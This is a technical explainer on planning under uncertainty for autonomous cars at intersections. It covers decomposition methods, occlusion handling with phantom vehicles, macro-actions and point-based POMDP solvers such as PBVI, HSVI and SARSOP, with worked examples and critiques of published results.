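For some solvers, leaving cars out matters less than you would expect from the number of states. Hubmann remarks that cars with no influence on the ego car's reward do not make the problem harder for a search that starts from the current belief, although one might expect the difficulty to grow exponentially with the number of vehicles and routes. Such a search simulates possible futures without visiting most of the joint states, and an irrelevant car in those simulations does not change which action is best. Hubmann also noticed that additional relevant cars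 could speed up the search, because they block some of the options it would otherwise explore for the ego car.

These observations come from using the planner, and no experiment in the thesis varies the number of cars systematically. Extra cars also add computation to each simulation. Zhang and colleagues note that a solver may call the simulation model thousands to millions of times in one planning cycle, and that a conventional model checks the ego car against every other road user on every call. An irrelevant car then increases computation roughly in proportion to the number of checks, which is far less than a factor of 3,000. The increase can be larger if the search treats each position of that car as a separate observation, so solvers group similar observations.

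### One road user at a time

When many road users are relevant, a planner can solve a small problem for each and combine the answers. Let Qᵢ(bᵢ, a) be the expected total reward for taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, if road user i were the only one present. The planner computes these values in advance. On the road, it looks them up for each road user and approximates the value of the whole scene by one of two rules:

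Q(b, a) ≈ Σᵢ Qᵢ(bᵢ, a)  or  Q(b, a) ≈ minᵢ Qᵢ(bᵢ, a)

The planner then takes the action with the highest combined value. A problem with the ego car and one other car has 4.5 million joint states on the grid above. Three such problems have 13.5 million in total, compared with 4 × 10¹³ for the joint problem. If the other road users all interact with the ego car in the same way, like pedestrians at one crosswalk, one solution works for all of them.

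Adding up the values for each car can select a different action than taking their minimum. Suppose there are five other cars. Going has a value of 0.95 for four of them and 0.5 for the fifth, which is close. Waiting has a value of 0.8 for each. The sums are 4.3 for going and 4.0 for waiting, so the ego car goes despite the danger from the fifth car. The minima are 0.5 for going and 0.8 for waiting, so with that rule the ego car waits. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) uses the minimum so that the most critical pedestrian determines the action.

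The minimum is a relatively cautious estimate, but it can still exceed the true value, even if the road users move independently, because it counts the risk from only one of them. If two cars each carry an independent 10% risk of collision, the combined risk is 19%, but the minimum counts only 10%. Each small problem also assumes that the ego car will later choose the best actions for dealing with that road user alone. The best plan may be to roll forward and then brake to let a car from the left pass, but to roll forward and then accelerate ahead of a car from the right. Rolling forward then gets a high value in both problems, even though the ego car cannot both brake and accelerate afterwards.

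Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this error by learning a correction. They write the value of the full problem as

Q(s, a) ≈ Q_low(s, a) + δ(s, a)

where Q_low is the sum or minimum and δ is the output of a neural network that receives the whole scene as input. The network learns by trial and error in simulation, while Q_low stays fixed. If Q_low were already exact, the network would only have to learn to output zero. If Q_low were random, learning the correction would be as hard as learning the full problem from nothing.

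The test scenario is a crosswalk partly hidden behind an obstacle, with up to ten pedestrians. The ego car approaches at 6 to 8 m/s and chooses among four accelerations every half second. It receives +1 for getting across, −1 for a collision and 0 for taking longer than 20 seconds, and a discount factor of 0.99 makes earlier crossings worth more. The full state has 22 dimensions, while each single-pedestrian problem has four. Each method could use one million training samples. With the correction, half of these went to solving the single-pedestrian problem and half to training the network. The table gives the average crossing time of the fastest policy that had no collisions in 1,000 simulations.

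| Method | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Minimum | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |
| Network trained on the full problem | 10.70 s | – |

Both simple rules beat the network trained on the full problem, even though they ignore how the pedestrians' risks combine. This result reflects the difficulty of training on 22 dimensions with limited training as much as the quality of the rules, and the gap narrowed as the researchers allowed more training. The evidence for safety is also limited, because a policy with no collisions in 1,000 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%, and the researchers picked these policies from a larger set based on their simulation results.

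### When other drivers react to one another

In the crosswalk simulation, pedestrians ignore the car and each other, so the test satisfies the independence assumption behind the small problems. Drivers violate that assumption because they react to each other. If two cars approach in single file and the first slows down to turn, the small problem for the second car leaves out the first. The second car is then predicted to drive straight through the space the first occupies and reach the junction early, so the ego car waits for a car that is stuck. The error can also be dangerous, because the second driver may swing out to overtake the first car, which a model without the first car could not explain.

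Splitting the scene into separate problems also discards evidence. An oncoming driver who brakes for no visible reason may have seen a pedestrian hidden from the ego car. A planner that models the driver and the possible pedestrian in separate problems cannot use the braking as evidence that the pedestrian is there.

*Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, 2018) proposes grouping the ego car with two other road users. Such a group can represent one driver reacting to another, or one car hiding another from view. The computation grows steeply, because a group of three cars has 13.5 billion joint states on the grid above, and ten other road users form 45 such groups. These groups still can't represent chains of reactions through three or more drivers. A learned correction could in principle account for those chains, since its network takes the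 whole scene as input, but only if the simulated drivers in training react realistically.

In *Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein (2017) combine actions instead of values. Their model, MODIA, uses a small library of decision problems solved in advance, for example one for a crossing car and one for a pedestrian. When the ego car encounters a road user, the system creates a copy of the matching problem with its own belief. The number of copies can change during the drive. Each copy recommends an action, and the system selects the one with the highest priority in a fixed order.

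If stopping ranks highest, one recommendation to stop is enough to stop the car. This rule is simple and easy to check, but Bouton and colleagues object that it ignores how much each action is worth. If one copy values stopping at 0.81 and going at 0.80, the car would stop even if five others value going at 0.95 and stopping at 0.6. Under the minimum rule, the car would go, since the lowest value for going is 0.80 and the lowest for stopping is 0.6.

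Wray and colleagues tested the system in six scenarios in an industry-standard vehicle simulator and on a prototype car. *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (Wray, 2019) reports that the prototype used the system at intersections on public roads. These tests are evidence that the method runs on a real car with changing numbers of road users, but they do not measure how much splitting the scene into single problems worsens the car's decisions.

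### Hidden parts of the road

So far every relevant road user has been visible. When a building or a parked truck blocks the view, the planner could treat the hidden road as empty, which is dangerous, or as permanently occupied, which may keep the car from ever moving. A full belief over what might be there is large. It had 601 possibilities in the earlier example of a partly hidden side road.

The occlusion planner in Hubmann's thesis represents all the cars that might be in a hidden lane with one phantom vehicle. An existence variable g is 1 if the hidden stretch has traffic and 0 if it does not. The phantom's front is at the edge of what the ego car can see, its body extends back infinitely, and it travels at 1.3 times the speed limit. A real car in the hidden stretch that stays below that speed will not reach the junction before the phantom. *A POMDP Maneuver Planner for Occlusions in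 Urban Scenarios* explains that the phantom represents the whole set of places hidden cars could reach, so the planner does not have to sample them one by one.

During planning, the model also computes how far the ego car could see along each lane from every position it might reach. If a simulated step reveals a new stretch of road and traffic exists there, the model samples whether a car appears, with a probability proportional to the length revealed. At Hubmann's density of one car per 100 metres, revealing 20 metres gives a 20% chance. If a car appears, it drives towards the junction at the phantom's speed. Otherwise, the phantom moves back to the new edge of view.

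This makes the ego car edge forward because it sees more of the crossing lane as it gets closer. Suppose the corner of a building is 4 metres to the side of the ego car's path, and the middle of the lane it has to cross is 4 metres beyond the building's front. From e metres before the front, the ego car can see 4 · (1 + 4/e) metres along that lane. That is 8 metres of lane from 4 metres back, 12 from 2 metres back and 36 from half a metre back. A phantom driving at a speed limit of 5.5 m/s covers 22 metres in four seconds, so if the ego car needs four seconds to clear the lane, it has to see at least that far.

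From 2 metres back, the car cannot see a 17-metre stretch of road, which has a 17% chance of containing another car. Hubmann's planner subtracts 20,000 points for a collision and 400 points per second for each metre per second below the desired speed. Pulling out immediately would lose an expected 3,400 points from collisions. Standing still loses 2,200 points every second and never improves the view. Moving 1.4 metres forward in one second loses about 1,640 points, excluding a small penalty for accelerating, and reveals the hidden stretch while the car can still stop short of the lane. The planner needs no special rule for creeping forward because the expected reward already includes the value of a better view.

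A planner that considers only the present view plans as if it will see no more at the junction than it does now, so it plans a stop and revises the plan once the view opens. Hubmann compared such a planner with the POMDP planner and with one that was given the position of every hidden car. The ego car had to pass the corner of a house at a speed limit of 5.5 m/s, with either no hidden car or one that started from one of seven positions. It made 50 runs for each case.

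| Hidden car | Present view only | POMDP | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 s | 11.5 s | 11.2 s |
| Position 3 | 15.3 s | 15.4 s | 13.9 s |
| Position 4 | 16.2 s | 10.7 s | 10.2 s |
| Average of all eight cases | 14.2 s | 12.1 s | 11.5 s |

Hubmann describes the planner with the present view as 30% slower on average than the POMDP planner, but the published times give a figure of about 18%. The difference also varied widely by position. The POMDP planner saved more than five seconds for position 4 but no time for position 3, where it accelerated and braked more. The comparison covered crossing time and acceleration but not collision rates.

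When the obstacle was a car turning ahead of the ego car, the POMDP planner was clearly faster in only one of eight cases, taking 12.2 seconds to the other planner's 14.3. In the other seven, their times were within about 0.3 seconds of each other. The turning car soon drives away and opens the view whatever the ego car does, so planning for a better view gains little.

In another simulated left turn, the ego car could not see far enough from anywhere on its normal path, and it waited at the intersection indefinitely when the planner controlled only its speed. When the planner could also shift the car sideways, the car moved to a position with a better view and completed the turn. But here Hubmann had added a separate reward for seeing more of the road, because the combined problem was too hard to solve in the time available. The result therefore does not show that the planner would have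 moved the car sideways for a better view without that reward.

The phantom protects against cars that stay in mapped lanes and drive below 1.3 times the speed limit. It does not cover a child running out between parked cars or a cyclist on the wrong side of the road, unless the designers add phantoms for them. It also tends to make the ego car too cautious, because a phantom never yields and is endlessly long, so it never finishes passing. The phantom also leaves out what the ego car observed earlier. If the ego car has just detected a single car disappearing behind a truck, the phantom still represents only the possibility of some traffic there. Hubmann mentions other work that keeps tracking such a car through the hidden area, with a separate hypothesis for each thing it might do there.

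Each additional hidden lane adds an existence variable, and the planner must recompute what the car can see at every simulated step. *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception* (Jia, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists high computational complexity among the unsolved problems of recent methods for occluded scenes and uses reinforcement learning instead.

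## Fewer actions and fewer decision steps

A compact state makes each simulated future cheaper to compute. The number of possible futures still depends on how many actions the ego car can choose from and how often it chooses. Over eight seconds, three typical designs compare as follows:

| Actions | Decisions | Action sequences | Histories with 10 kinds of observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 accelerations, every 0.25 s | 32 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁵¹ |
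| 4 accelerations, every 1 s | 8 | 65,536 | 6.6 × 10¹² |
| 9 macro-actions of 2 s each | 4 | 6,561 | 6.6 × 10⁷ |

A macro-action is an action that lasts several time steps, such as "follow the lane for two seconds". The values in the last column fall faster than those in the column before it because removing a decision also removes a round of observations.

A plan with longer steps reacts later to what the ego car observes. Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², which stops it in 12.5 metres. If it holds its speed for one more step to learn what another driver will do, it must start that step at least 15 metres from the junction to be able to stop in time with steps of 0.25 seconds, 22.5 metres with steps of one second and 32.5 metres with steps of two seconds. The real car can brake sooner because the planner replans several times a second. But the search does not account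 for replanning, so it undervalues approaching at speed while the other driver's intention becomes clearer.

Hubmann chose one-second steps so that the search could look eight to ten seconds ahead after 200 milliseconds of computation. Because the next observation in the search tree is one second away, the planner keeps simulating possible futures until that observation arrives, and outputs an improved plan every 200 milliseconds.

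Shortening the horizon also saves computation. With one-second steps, a four-second horizon has only 256 action sequences. But a car that starts from rest at 2 m/s² needs four seconds to travel 16 metres, roughly enough to clear a two-lane road. If it first waits for two seconds, it has moved only 4 metres when the four-second plan ends. The calculation then leaves out both the reward for getting across and any collision in the far lane.

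### Fixing the path and planning only the speed

Steering multiplies the number of actions. Four accelerations combined with five steering angles make 20 actions, so eight decisions allow 2.6 × 10¹⁰ sequences, 390,625 times as many as without steering. With path-velocity decomposition, the planner avoids this growth by first finding a path that the car can physically follow without hitting static obstacles. It then plans only the speed along that path, taking moving road users into account.

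When the ego car's path is fixed, another car blocks part of that path for a limited time. Say a crossing car will occupy the stretch from 20 to 24 metres along the path between the third and the fifth second. The ego car can pass first if it averages more than 8 m/s for three seconds, or second if it averages less than 4 m/s for five. Speeds in between lead to a conflict. Choosing a speed profile therefore also determines who goes first, so the planner does not need a separate rule for that.

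Planning path and speed separately suits most crossings, where the lanes largely determine the path and the conflict is about who reaches the crossing point first. Hubmann explains that this split works as long as the path does not depend on the speed. In a lane change it does, because a three-second manoeuvre covers 24 metres at 8 m/s but 45 metres at 15 m/s, and the ego car's speed also determines which gap it ends up beside. Hubmann's merging planner therefore chooses sideways and forward motion together.

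A car on a fixed path also cannot give a cyclist more room or move sideways to see past an obstacle. If a van stops and blocks the path, the car can only slow down because it cannot steer around the van.

### Coarse and fine sets of accelerations

Earlier intersection planners typically let the ego car choose among three to five accelerations, as Taş, Hauser and Lauer (2021) note in *Efficient Sampling in POMDPs with Lipschitz Bandits for Motion Planning*. Bouton and colleagues, for example, used four, ranging from −4 to 2 m/s². If the best deceleration is 1.3 m/s² but the planner can choose only 0 or −2 m/s², it has to alternate between them, and the passengers feel every switch.

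The trajectory planner smooths this out, but the car then drifts from the behavior planner's original plan. It drifts because the trajectory planner optimizes comfort, while the behavior planner weighs comfort against delay and collisions, and because the controller follows the smoothed trajectory only approximately. If each new plan started from the car's measured position, a small deviation could make the behavior planner switch from passing ahead of another car to passing behind it. Hubmann avoids such switches by starting each new plan from the position the car should have reached under the previous plan.

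Taş and colleagues tried to make planning with finely spaced actions computationally feasible. Their planner had up to 33 accelerations between −3 and 1 m/s², spaced 0.125 m/s² apart, which gives 1.4 × 10¹² sequences over eight decisions. Sampling-based planners usually choose which action to simulate next using an upper confidence bound, which is the action's average result so far plus a bonus for having been tried rarely. This bound is calculated separately for each action, so a thousand bad results for −1 m/s² do not change the estimate for −0.875 m/s², although the two accelerations lead to almost the same motion.

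The alternative rule, called a Lipschitz bandit, assumes that similar actions have similar values:

|μ(a) − μ(a′)| ≤ L · |a − a′|

Here μ(a) is the expected reward of acceleration a, and L is a constant that the designers set. With L = 2,000, as in the experiments, the expected rewards of neighboring accelerations can differ by at most 250 points. Results for one acceleration limit the plausible rewards of all the others, so the planner can focus on a promising range sooner.

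Collisions violate the assumption, because a tiny change in acceleration can turn a near miss into a crash. In one test scenario without any uncertainty, every acceleration between −2.0 and −0.2 m/s² led to a collision, and the value jumped at both ends of that range. Taş and colleagues found that the jumps become slopes once the planner averages over uncertain positions, speeds and reactions. Their model contributes to this smoothing by varying other drivers' accelerations with a standard deviation of 3 m/s², nearly as wide as the ego car's whole range of choices. The assumption fails with less uncertainty and tens of millions of samples.

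In the scenario with an imminent collision and 33 accelerations to choose from, the usual rule's choice after 20,000 simulated futures was still twice as far from the best one as the Lipschitz rule's. With only a few accelerations to choose from, the two rules did about equally well. In one of the two intersection scenarios, the plain Lipschitz rule was the slowest to find the best of 33 accelerations, because misleading roll-outs (quick simulations with a simple driving rule) drew it to the wrong part of the range. A version that also tracked how much the results varied did best there. The Lipschitz rules never took more than 10% longer to run.

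However, the extra accelerations hardly changed the decision. In all three scenarios, the best of 33 accelerations was within 0.125 m/s² of the best of five. A finer set can make the ride smoother, but a trajectory planner already does that with far less computation. Taş and colleagues did not use a continuous set because methods for continuous actions try a new value every time, so they never return to the same action often enough to build a search tree. The discrete set covers only comfortable accelerations, so no plan can contain an emergency stop.

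### A choice of turning points

For left turns, giving the planner a few paths instead of one can restore some of its freedom. Drivers who turn left across oncoming traffic often creep straight ahead, wait, and turn sharply once the way is clear. Shu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, call the places where the sharp turn begins critical turning points and give their planner three of them.

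The three paths lie within a square with sides L that contains all the possible left turns. Path i runs straight for cᵢL, follows a quarter circle of radius (1 − cᵢ)L, and continues straight into the exit road. In a 20-metre square, a car that starts turning after 5 metres follows a curve with a radius of 15 metres, and one that starts turning after 15 metres follows a tighter curve with a radius of 5 metres.

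At each decision, the ego car chooses one of nine accelerations from −4 to 4 m/s² and whether to turn at the next turning point. After it chooses to turn, it chooses only the acceleration. Because there are only three paths, the choice of path at most triples the number of distinct motions, whereas a choice of five steering angles at each of eight decisions would multiply that number by 390,625.

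In simulation, the planner chose a path based on what the oncoming car did. When that car turned off quickly, the ego car took the earliest and shortest turn. When it turned off slowly, the ego car took the middle path. When it went straight on, the ego car crept forward to the last turning point and waited. In that case, the ego car got through the intersection about 1.5 seconds sooner than it did with a planner that had a single quarter-circle path, which brought it to a complete stop farther back.

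These tests involved one oncoming car at a constant speed and no sensor noise. The reward function also included a bonus for moving towards the exit, which Shu and colleagues call crucial for choosing a path. Some of the creeping therefore comes from that bonus and not from the value of waiting closer. To show that the turning points exist, they used the k-means algorithm to group the places where real drivers began to steer hard. But k-means returns as many groups as its user requests, so this is weak evidence that drivers favor particular places.

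In a longer thesis with the same main title, Shu (2020) applied the method to intersections with different numbers of lanes and median widths. Shu points out that even a single path can be hard to generate automatically at irregular intersections. With three paths, the ego car still cannot straighten out after it starts to turn, or wait at an angle that none of the paths includes.

### Driving policies as actions

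In multipolicy decision-making, the planner chooses from a short list of complete driving policies, such as keeping the ego car in its lane or changing to the left. Hubmann describes such a planner that also assumes every other driver is following one of a few policies, and infers which one from how that driver's car has moved. The planner then simulates each of its own policies against the likely policies of the others and adopts the one with the highest expected reward. With three policies and 50 sampled futures, it needs 150 simulations, however many seconds each one covers.

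Later planners, including those that use guided branching, score sequences of actions in the same way. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object in *BoT-Drive* that all these planners are open-loop, since they never update the belief about other drivers during a simulation. A policy can still react to what happens, for example by keeping its distance from the car ahead. But the planner cannot work out that it should keep its lane for now and change only if the driver beside it slows down. Someone would have to add that rule to the list of policies. For the same reason, the planner gives no credit for moving slightly towards the next lane to find out whether a driver there will yield.

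Their own planner, first called BoT-Drive and renamed Hi-Drive in the journal version (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), keeps the short list but searches over it in closed loop. The ego car can follow the lane, change to the left or change to the right. Each of these three actions is a driver model, a small program that steers and uses the Intelligent Driver Model to set the speed. The lane-change model also checks that there is enough space and that the car behind would not have to brake much. The planner uses the same models to interpret other drivers. For each driver, it keeps a probability for every model and an estimate of driving style, such as desired speed.

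Lane following lasts two seconds and a lane change lasts four, and the planning horizon is nine seconds. Only 11 sequences of these actions fill exactly eight seconds. The simulation still runs in 0.2-second steps within each action, so the ego car can brake behind a slowing vehicle ahead before the action ends. The search tree branches only on the last observation of each action, so a plan cannot include breaking off a lane change halfway in response to a new observation.

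Jin and colleagues compared planners on 100 traffic scenes recorded in Shanghai, each about 40 seconds long:

| Planner | Collisions | Missed goals | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single most likely future | 2.0% | 0% | 42.75 s |
| Multipolicy decision-making | 1.9% | 0% | 42.37 s |
| Closed-loop POMDP over behaviors | 1.8% | 0.1% | 41.36 s |
| Hi-Drive, 4-second horizon | 0% | 1.1% | 43.09 s |
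| Hi-Drive, 9-second horizon | 0% | 0% | 41.44 s |

Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to isolating the effect of updating the belief within the plan, which saved about one second out of 42 and made almost no difference to collisions. Hi-Drive's better safety record depends partly on a later stage that refines the trajectory. When that stage did not give dangerous cases extra weight, Hi-Drive collided in 1% of runs. The shorter horizon did not cause collisions, but the car reached its goal later and sometimes missed it.

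The researchers also tested Hi-Drive on nuPlan, a benchmark that replays recorded urban scenes for 15 seconds each. In these tests, simulated traffic reacted to the ego car. The score, out of 100, combines safety, progress, comfort and staying on the road. On 1,118 regular scenes, Hi-Drive scored 92.57 and PDM, the winner of the 2023 nuPlan competition, scored 92.11. On 272 hard scenes, Hi-Drive scored 81.32 and PDM 76.07. The collision rates correspond to 9 collisions for Hi-Drive and 24 for PDM in the regular scenes. In the hard scenes, they correspond to 12 and 13, so most of Hi-Drive's lead there came from better progress rather than fewer collisions.

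In their later *Vec-QMDP* tests, Jin and colleagues measured slightly higher scores for Hi-Drive in reactive traffic, 93.01 on the regular scenes and 83.07 on the hard ones, and a planning time of 503 milliseconds on a server processor. The 2024 paper gives ten plans a second as an example replanning rate, which would leave only 100 milliseconds for each plan. Reducing the number of actions does not by itself make a planner fast enough, because the planner must still simulate all the surrounding traffic in many sampled futures for every action.

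The nuPlan scores cover urban driving in general and do not separate out intersections, where the three actions are least suitable. On a single-lane approach, the planner excludes both lane changes, which leaves following the lane as the only action. The driver model and the stage that refines the trajectory, rather than the search, then determine whether the ego car pulls out or waits. No sequence of the three actions represents creeping forward for a better view or slowing slightly to see what another driver does.

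*Vec-QMDP* has more actions but a similar limitation. Each of its nine macro-actions lasts two seconds and combines one of three reference paths, such as the present lane or a neighboring one, with a sideways shift of −1, 0 or 1 metre. This is nearly the reverse of path-velocity decomposition, because the search chooses the path and the Intelligent Driver Model determines the speed. The ego car can move around an obstacle, which a planner with a fixed path cannot do, but the search cannot choose to approach a junction more slowly than that model would.

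### Macro-actions sampled during planning

The designers of these planners wrote the list of macro-actions in advance, so the planner can't choose a useful maneuver they didn't think of. *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generates macro-actions while the planner is running. It notes that existing online planners tend to perform poorly when looking more than about 15 steps ahead. An eight-second plan stays within that limit if each decision covers one second (8 steps), but exceeds it if each covers a quarter of a second (32 steps).

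Their planner draws a possible current state from the belief and a target state, such as the goal or a place from which the robot can observe more. A fast motion planner then finds a collision-free path between the two. This path becomes one macro-action, which the planner cut off at a set length in most of the simulated tests. The approach became practical only recently, when motion planners that check many positions in parallel reduced planning time to between tens of microseconds and tens of milliseconds per path.

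A planner that maximizes over actions has to evaluate every one of them, which defeats the purpose of sampling a large variety. Liang and colleagues therefore change the objective. They start from a reference policy, which gives the probability of sampling each macro-action, and subtract a penalty for departing from it. The value of a belief is then an average instead of a maximum:

V(b) = (1/η) · log E[exp(η · Q(b, a))]

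Q(b, a) is the value of macro-action a, E is the average over the reference policy, and η sets how much reward counts relative to the penalty. The planner can estimate this average by sampling macro-actions, so the computation depends on how many it samples rather than how many exist.

However, the best policy for this objective may not be the best one for the original POMDP. For example, if the reference policy is equally likely to choose two macro-actions with values of 0 and 2, the formula gives 1.43 for η = 1 and 1.86 for η = 5, and approaches the true maximum of 2 only as η grows. The gap is larger when the reference policy rarely samples the best macro-action.

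In seven simulated tasks, four in navigation and three with robot arms, the planner succeeded more often than the other planners tested, with horizons of up to 3,000 steps. It also steered a physical mobile robot around a moving pedestrian. None of the simulated tasks involved road traffic, where sampling useful macro-actions may be harder because the motion planner connects one place to another, and the best maneuver at a junction is often to wait a few metres short of it. The search can choose to wait there only if the sampler generates that maneuver.

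## Point-based methods that compute a policy before driving

Most of the planners described so far work online, alternating between planning for the current belief and acting while the car is moving. An offline planner computes a whole policy before the drive, so on the road the ego car only updates its belief and looks up the action. An offline planner can run for minutes or hours instead of 200 milliseconds, but its policy has to cover every belief the ego car may reach.

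Point-based methods made offline planning practical for problems with thousands of states by computing the value function only at a chosen set of beliefs. This works because the value function is convex and can be approximated by linear functions between those beliefs.

### The shape of the value function

With one decision left in the merge example, "go" has the alpha-vector (10, −100), whose entries are the rewards if the driver yields and if the driver does not. "Wait" has (−1, −1). If the driver yields with probability p, the expected reward is 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100 for going and −1 for waiting. Plotted against p, these are straight lines that cross at p = 0.9. The optimal value V₁ is the higher of the two, so it stays at −1 until p = 0.9 and then rises steeply to 10 at p = 1.

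This kind of function is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it consists of straight segments and its slope never decreases from left to right. With more than two states, the lines become planes in higher dimensions, but the function is still piecewise linear and convex.

The optimal value keeps this shape for any finite number of decisions. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2006), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, trace the result to work by Edward Sondik in 1971. In the Bellman equation, the planner multiplies the value of each possible next belief by the probability of the observation that leads to it. Bayes' rule divides by the same probability when it computes that belief, so the two cancel. For a vector α from the previous step, this leaves

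Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Z(s′, a, o) α(s′)

which is linear in the belief b. The planner then picks the best α for each observation, adds up the results and picks the best action. Sums and maxima of linear functions are again piecewise linear and convex, and the number of pieces stays finite.

Convexity also means that free information never lowers the expected reward. At p = 0.8 with one decision left, the ego car's best action is to wait, which has a value of −1. If it could find out beforehand which kind of driver it faces, it would go in 80% of cases and wait in the rest, for an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8. On the graph, a straight line between the two ends of V₁ has a height of 7.8 at p = 0.8, and a convex function never rises above such a line.

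### One backup at one belief

A backup uses known values to compute values for one more decision. An exact backup builds a vector for every way of assigning an old plan to each observation, while a point-based backup finds only the assignment that is best at one belief.

For the merge at p = 0.8, the planner starts from the two one-decision vectors and works out what each would contribute after each observation:

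| Driver's reaction to waiting | Next action | Contribution if the driver yields / does not yield | Average at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Go | 8 / −10 | 4.4 |
| Slows | Wait | −0.8 / −0.1 | −0.66 |
| Does not slow | Go | 2 / −90 | −16.4 |
| Does not slow | Wait | −0.2 / −0.9 | −0.34 |

The entry of 8, for example, is the reward of 10 for going multiplied by the probability of 0.8 that a yielding driver slows. Going has the higher average if the driver slows, and waiting has the higher average if not. Adding these two contributions to the reward for the first wait gives

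(−1, −1) + (8, −10) + (−0.2, −0.9) = (6.8, −11.9)

This is the vector for the plan "wait, then go if the driver slows", which the exact method also found. At p = 0.8 its value is 3.06, compared with −12 for going immediately, so the planner keeps this vector and discards the other.

The backup used a single belief but produced a line, 18.7p − 11.9, which gives the plan's value at every p. A grid that stored only the value 3.06 at p = 0.8 would lack the slope and would need many more points to cover the range where this plan is best.

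### Point-based value iteration

Point-based value iteration (PBVI) repeats such backups over a growing set of beliefs B:

1. Put the starting belief in B. Begin with one vector whose entries are all so low that no policy could do worse, such as R_min / (1 − γ), where R_min is the lowest possible reward for one step.
2. Back up every belief in B, keeping at most one vector for each. Repeat this once for each decision in the horizon.
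3. Expand B. From each belief in it, simulate each action once, draw an observation and compute the belief that follows. Of these new beliefs, add the one farthest from everything already in B.
4. Return to step 2 with the larger set, until the time runs out or the values are accurate enough.

In the merge example, waiting at p = 0.8 leads to p = 0.97 or p = 0.47. Once B contains these three beliefs, the backups for two decisions produce one vector for each: at 0.97, go at once; at 0.8, wait and see; and at 0.47, wait twice. These are the same three vectors that remain after pruning in the exact solution, so three beliefs are enough here to find the best plan at every belief.

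With |Γ| stored vectors, one round of backups takes about |S|²|A||O||Γ| operations to project the old vectors back through the model and |S||A||O||Γ||B| to choose among them. For 1,000 states, 4 actions, 10 observations, 100 beliefs and 100 vectors, that is about 4 × 10⁹ and 4 × 10⁸ operations, respectively. An exact backup of the same 100 vectors could produce up to 4 × 10²⁰ new ones, whereas the point-based set never holds more than 100, one per belief, however long the planning horizon is.

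PBVI ignores most histories, which keeps the set of vectors small and avoids much of the curse of history. Each vector still has an entry for every state, so the curse of dimensionality remains. Pineau and colleagues solved problems with around 1,000 states, ten times as many as more traditional methods could handle.

They also proved a bound on the error. Let δ be the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest one in B, measured in the same way as for the covering number. PBVI's value then differs from the optimal value for the same horizon by at most

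(R_max − R_min) · δ / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step.

Suppose PBVI has no vector for the plan that is best at some belief b′. At b, the nearest belief in B, it has a vector at least as good as the missing one. The missing vector can therefore be better at b′ by at most the distance from b to b′ times the largest difference between two entries, (R_max − R_min) / (1 − γ). Each further backup can add an error of the same size, but discounting shrinks the older errors, and their sum contributes the second factor of 1 / (1 − γ).

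The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee for driving. In a merge with one hidden variable, 101 evenly spaced values of p put every belief within 0.01 of the set. With a collision penalty of 10,000 and a discount factor of 0.95, the bound on the error is still 40,000, four times the collision penalty. The bound is more useful as a guide to choosing beliefs. Spreading them out tightens it, and it applies only to beliefs the ego car can reach.

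### HSVI: upper and lower bounds

Spacing beliefs evenly wastes computation on those where the decision is obvious. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2004) introduced HSVI, which focuses on beliefs where the value is still most uncertain. HSVI keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value function. The lower bound is a set of alpha-vectors, as in PBVI. The planner computes the upper bound by interpolating between values stored for a set of beliefs. Because the true value function is convex, the interpolated values cannot fall below it. The planner initializes the stored values by solving the problem as if the state were visible.

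Each trial follows one path forward from the starting belief. At every step, the planner takes the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is poor, exploring it lowers its upper bound until another action has a higher one. Choosing by the lower bound could keep the planner on a poor action forever, because exploring that action can only raise its lower bound. The planner then picks the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds, after allowing for a permitted error. Once the gap is small enough, the planner returns along the path and updates both bounds at each belief.

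The search, adapted to the two-decision merge, takes two trials. At p = 0.8, the lower bound starts at −2, the value of waiting twice, and the upper bound starts at 7.6, the average reward of a car that knows the driver's intention. The first trial selects waiting because it has the highest upper bound. It then explores the case in which the driver slows, which contributes most to the gap between the bounds because it is the likelier observation and its value could be anywhere between −1 and 9.67. The true value in that case is 6.67, and after this trial the bounds at p = 0.8 are 3.06 and about 4.3. The second trial explores the case in which the driver does not slow, and the upper bound falls to 3.06. The bounds now meet, which proves that no plan is better at p = 0.8 than the one found.

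On larger problems, the user can stop the search at any time, and the current policy is worse than the best one by at most the gap at the starting belief. This guarantee is much more useful than PBVI's bound because it depends on the problem at hand. Smith and Simmons measured speedups of more than 100 times over other solvers on some benchmarks, and their largest test had 12,545 states. However, the limit they proved on the number of updates is still exponential in the search depth. With 40 action-observation combinations, an initial gap of 10,000, a permitted error of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, that limit exceeds 10²⁹⁰.

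### SARSOP: beliefs that good policies reach

Many reachable beliefs follow from actions that no sensible driver would take. SARSOP (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) concentrates on beliefs reachable under optimal policies. Hsu and colleagues had shown that finding a good set of such beliefs is the hard part. Knowing exactly which beliefs the best policy reaches amounts to knowing the policy, so SARSOP approximates the set and improves it as it learns more.

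SARSOP explores much as HSVI does but decides differently when to stop following a path. It groups beliefs by their initial upper bound and by how spread out their probabilities are, then predicts a new belief's value from the average of its group. If the predicted value would raise the lower bound at the starting belief, SARSOP continues deeper. Otherwise it can often stop early, because other parts of the tree may already have narrowed the gap between the bounds at the starting belief enough.

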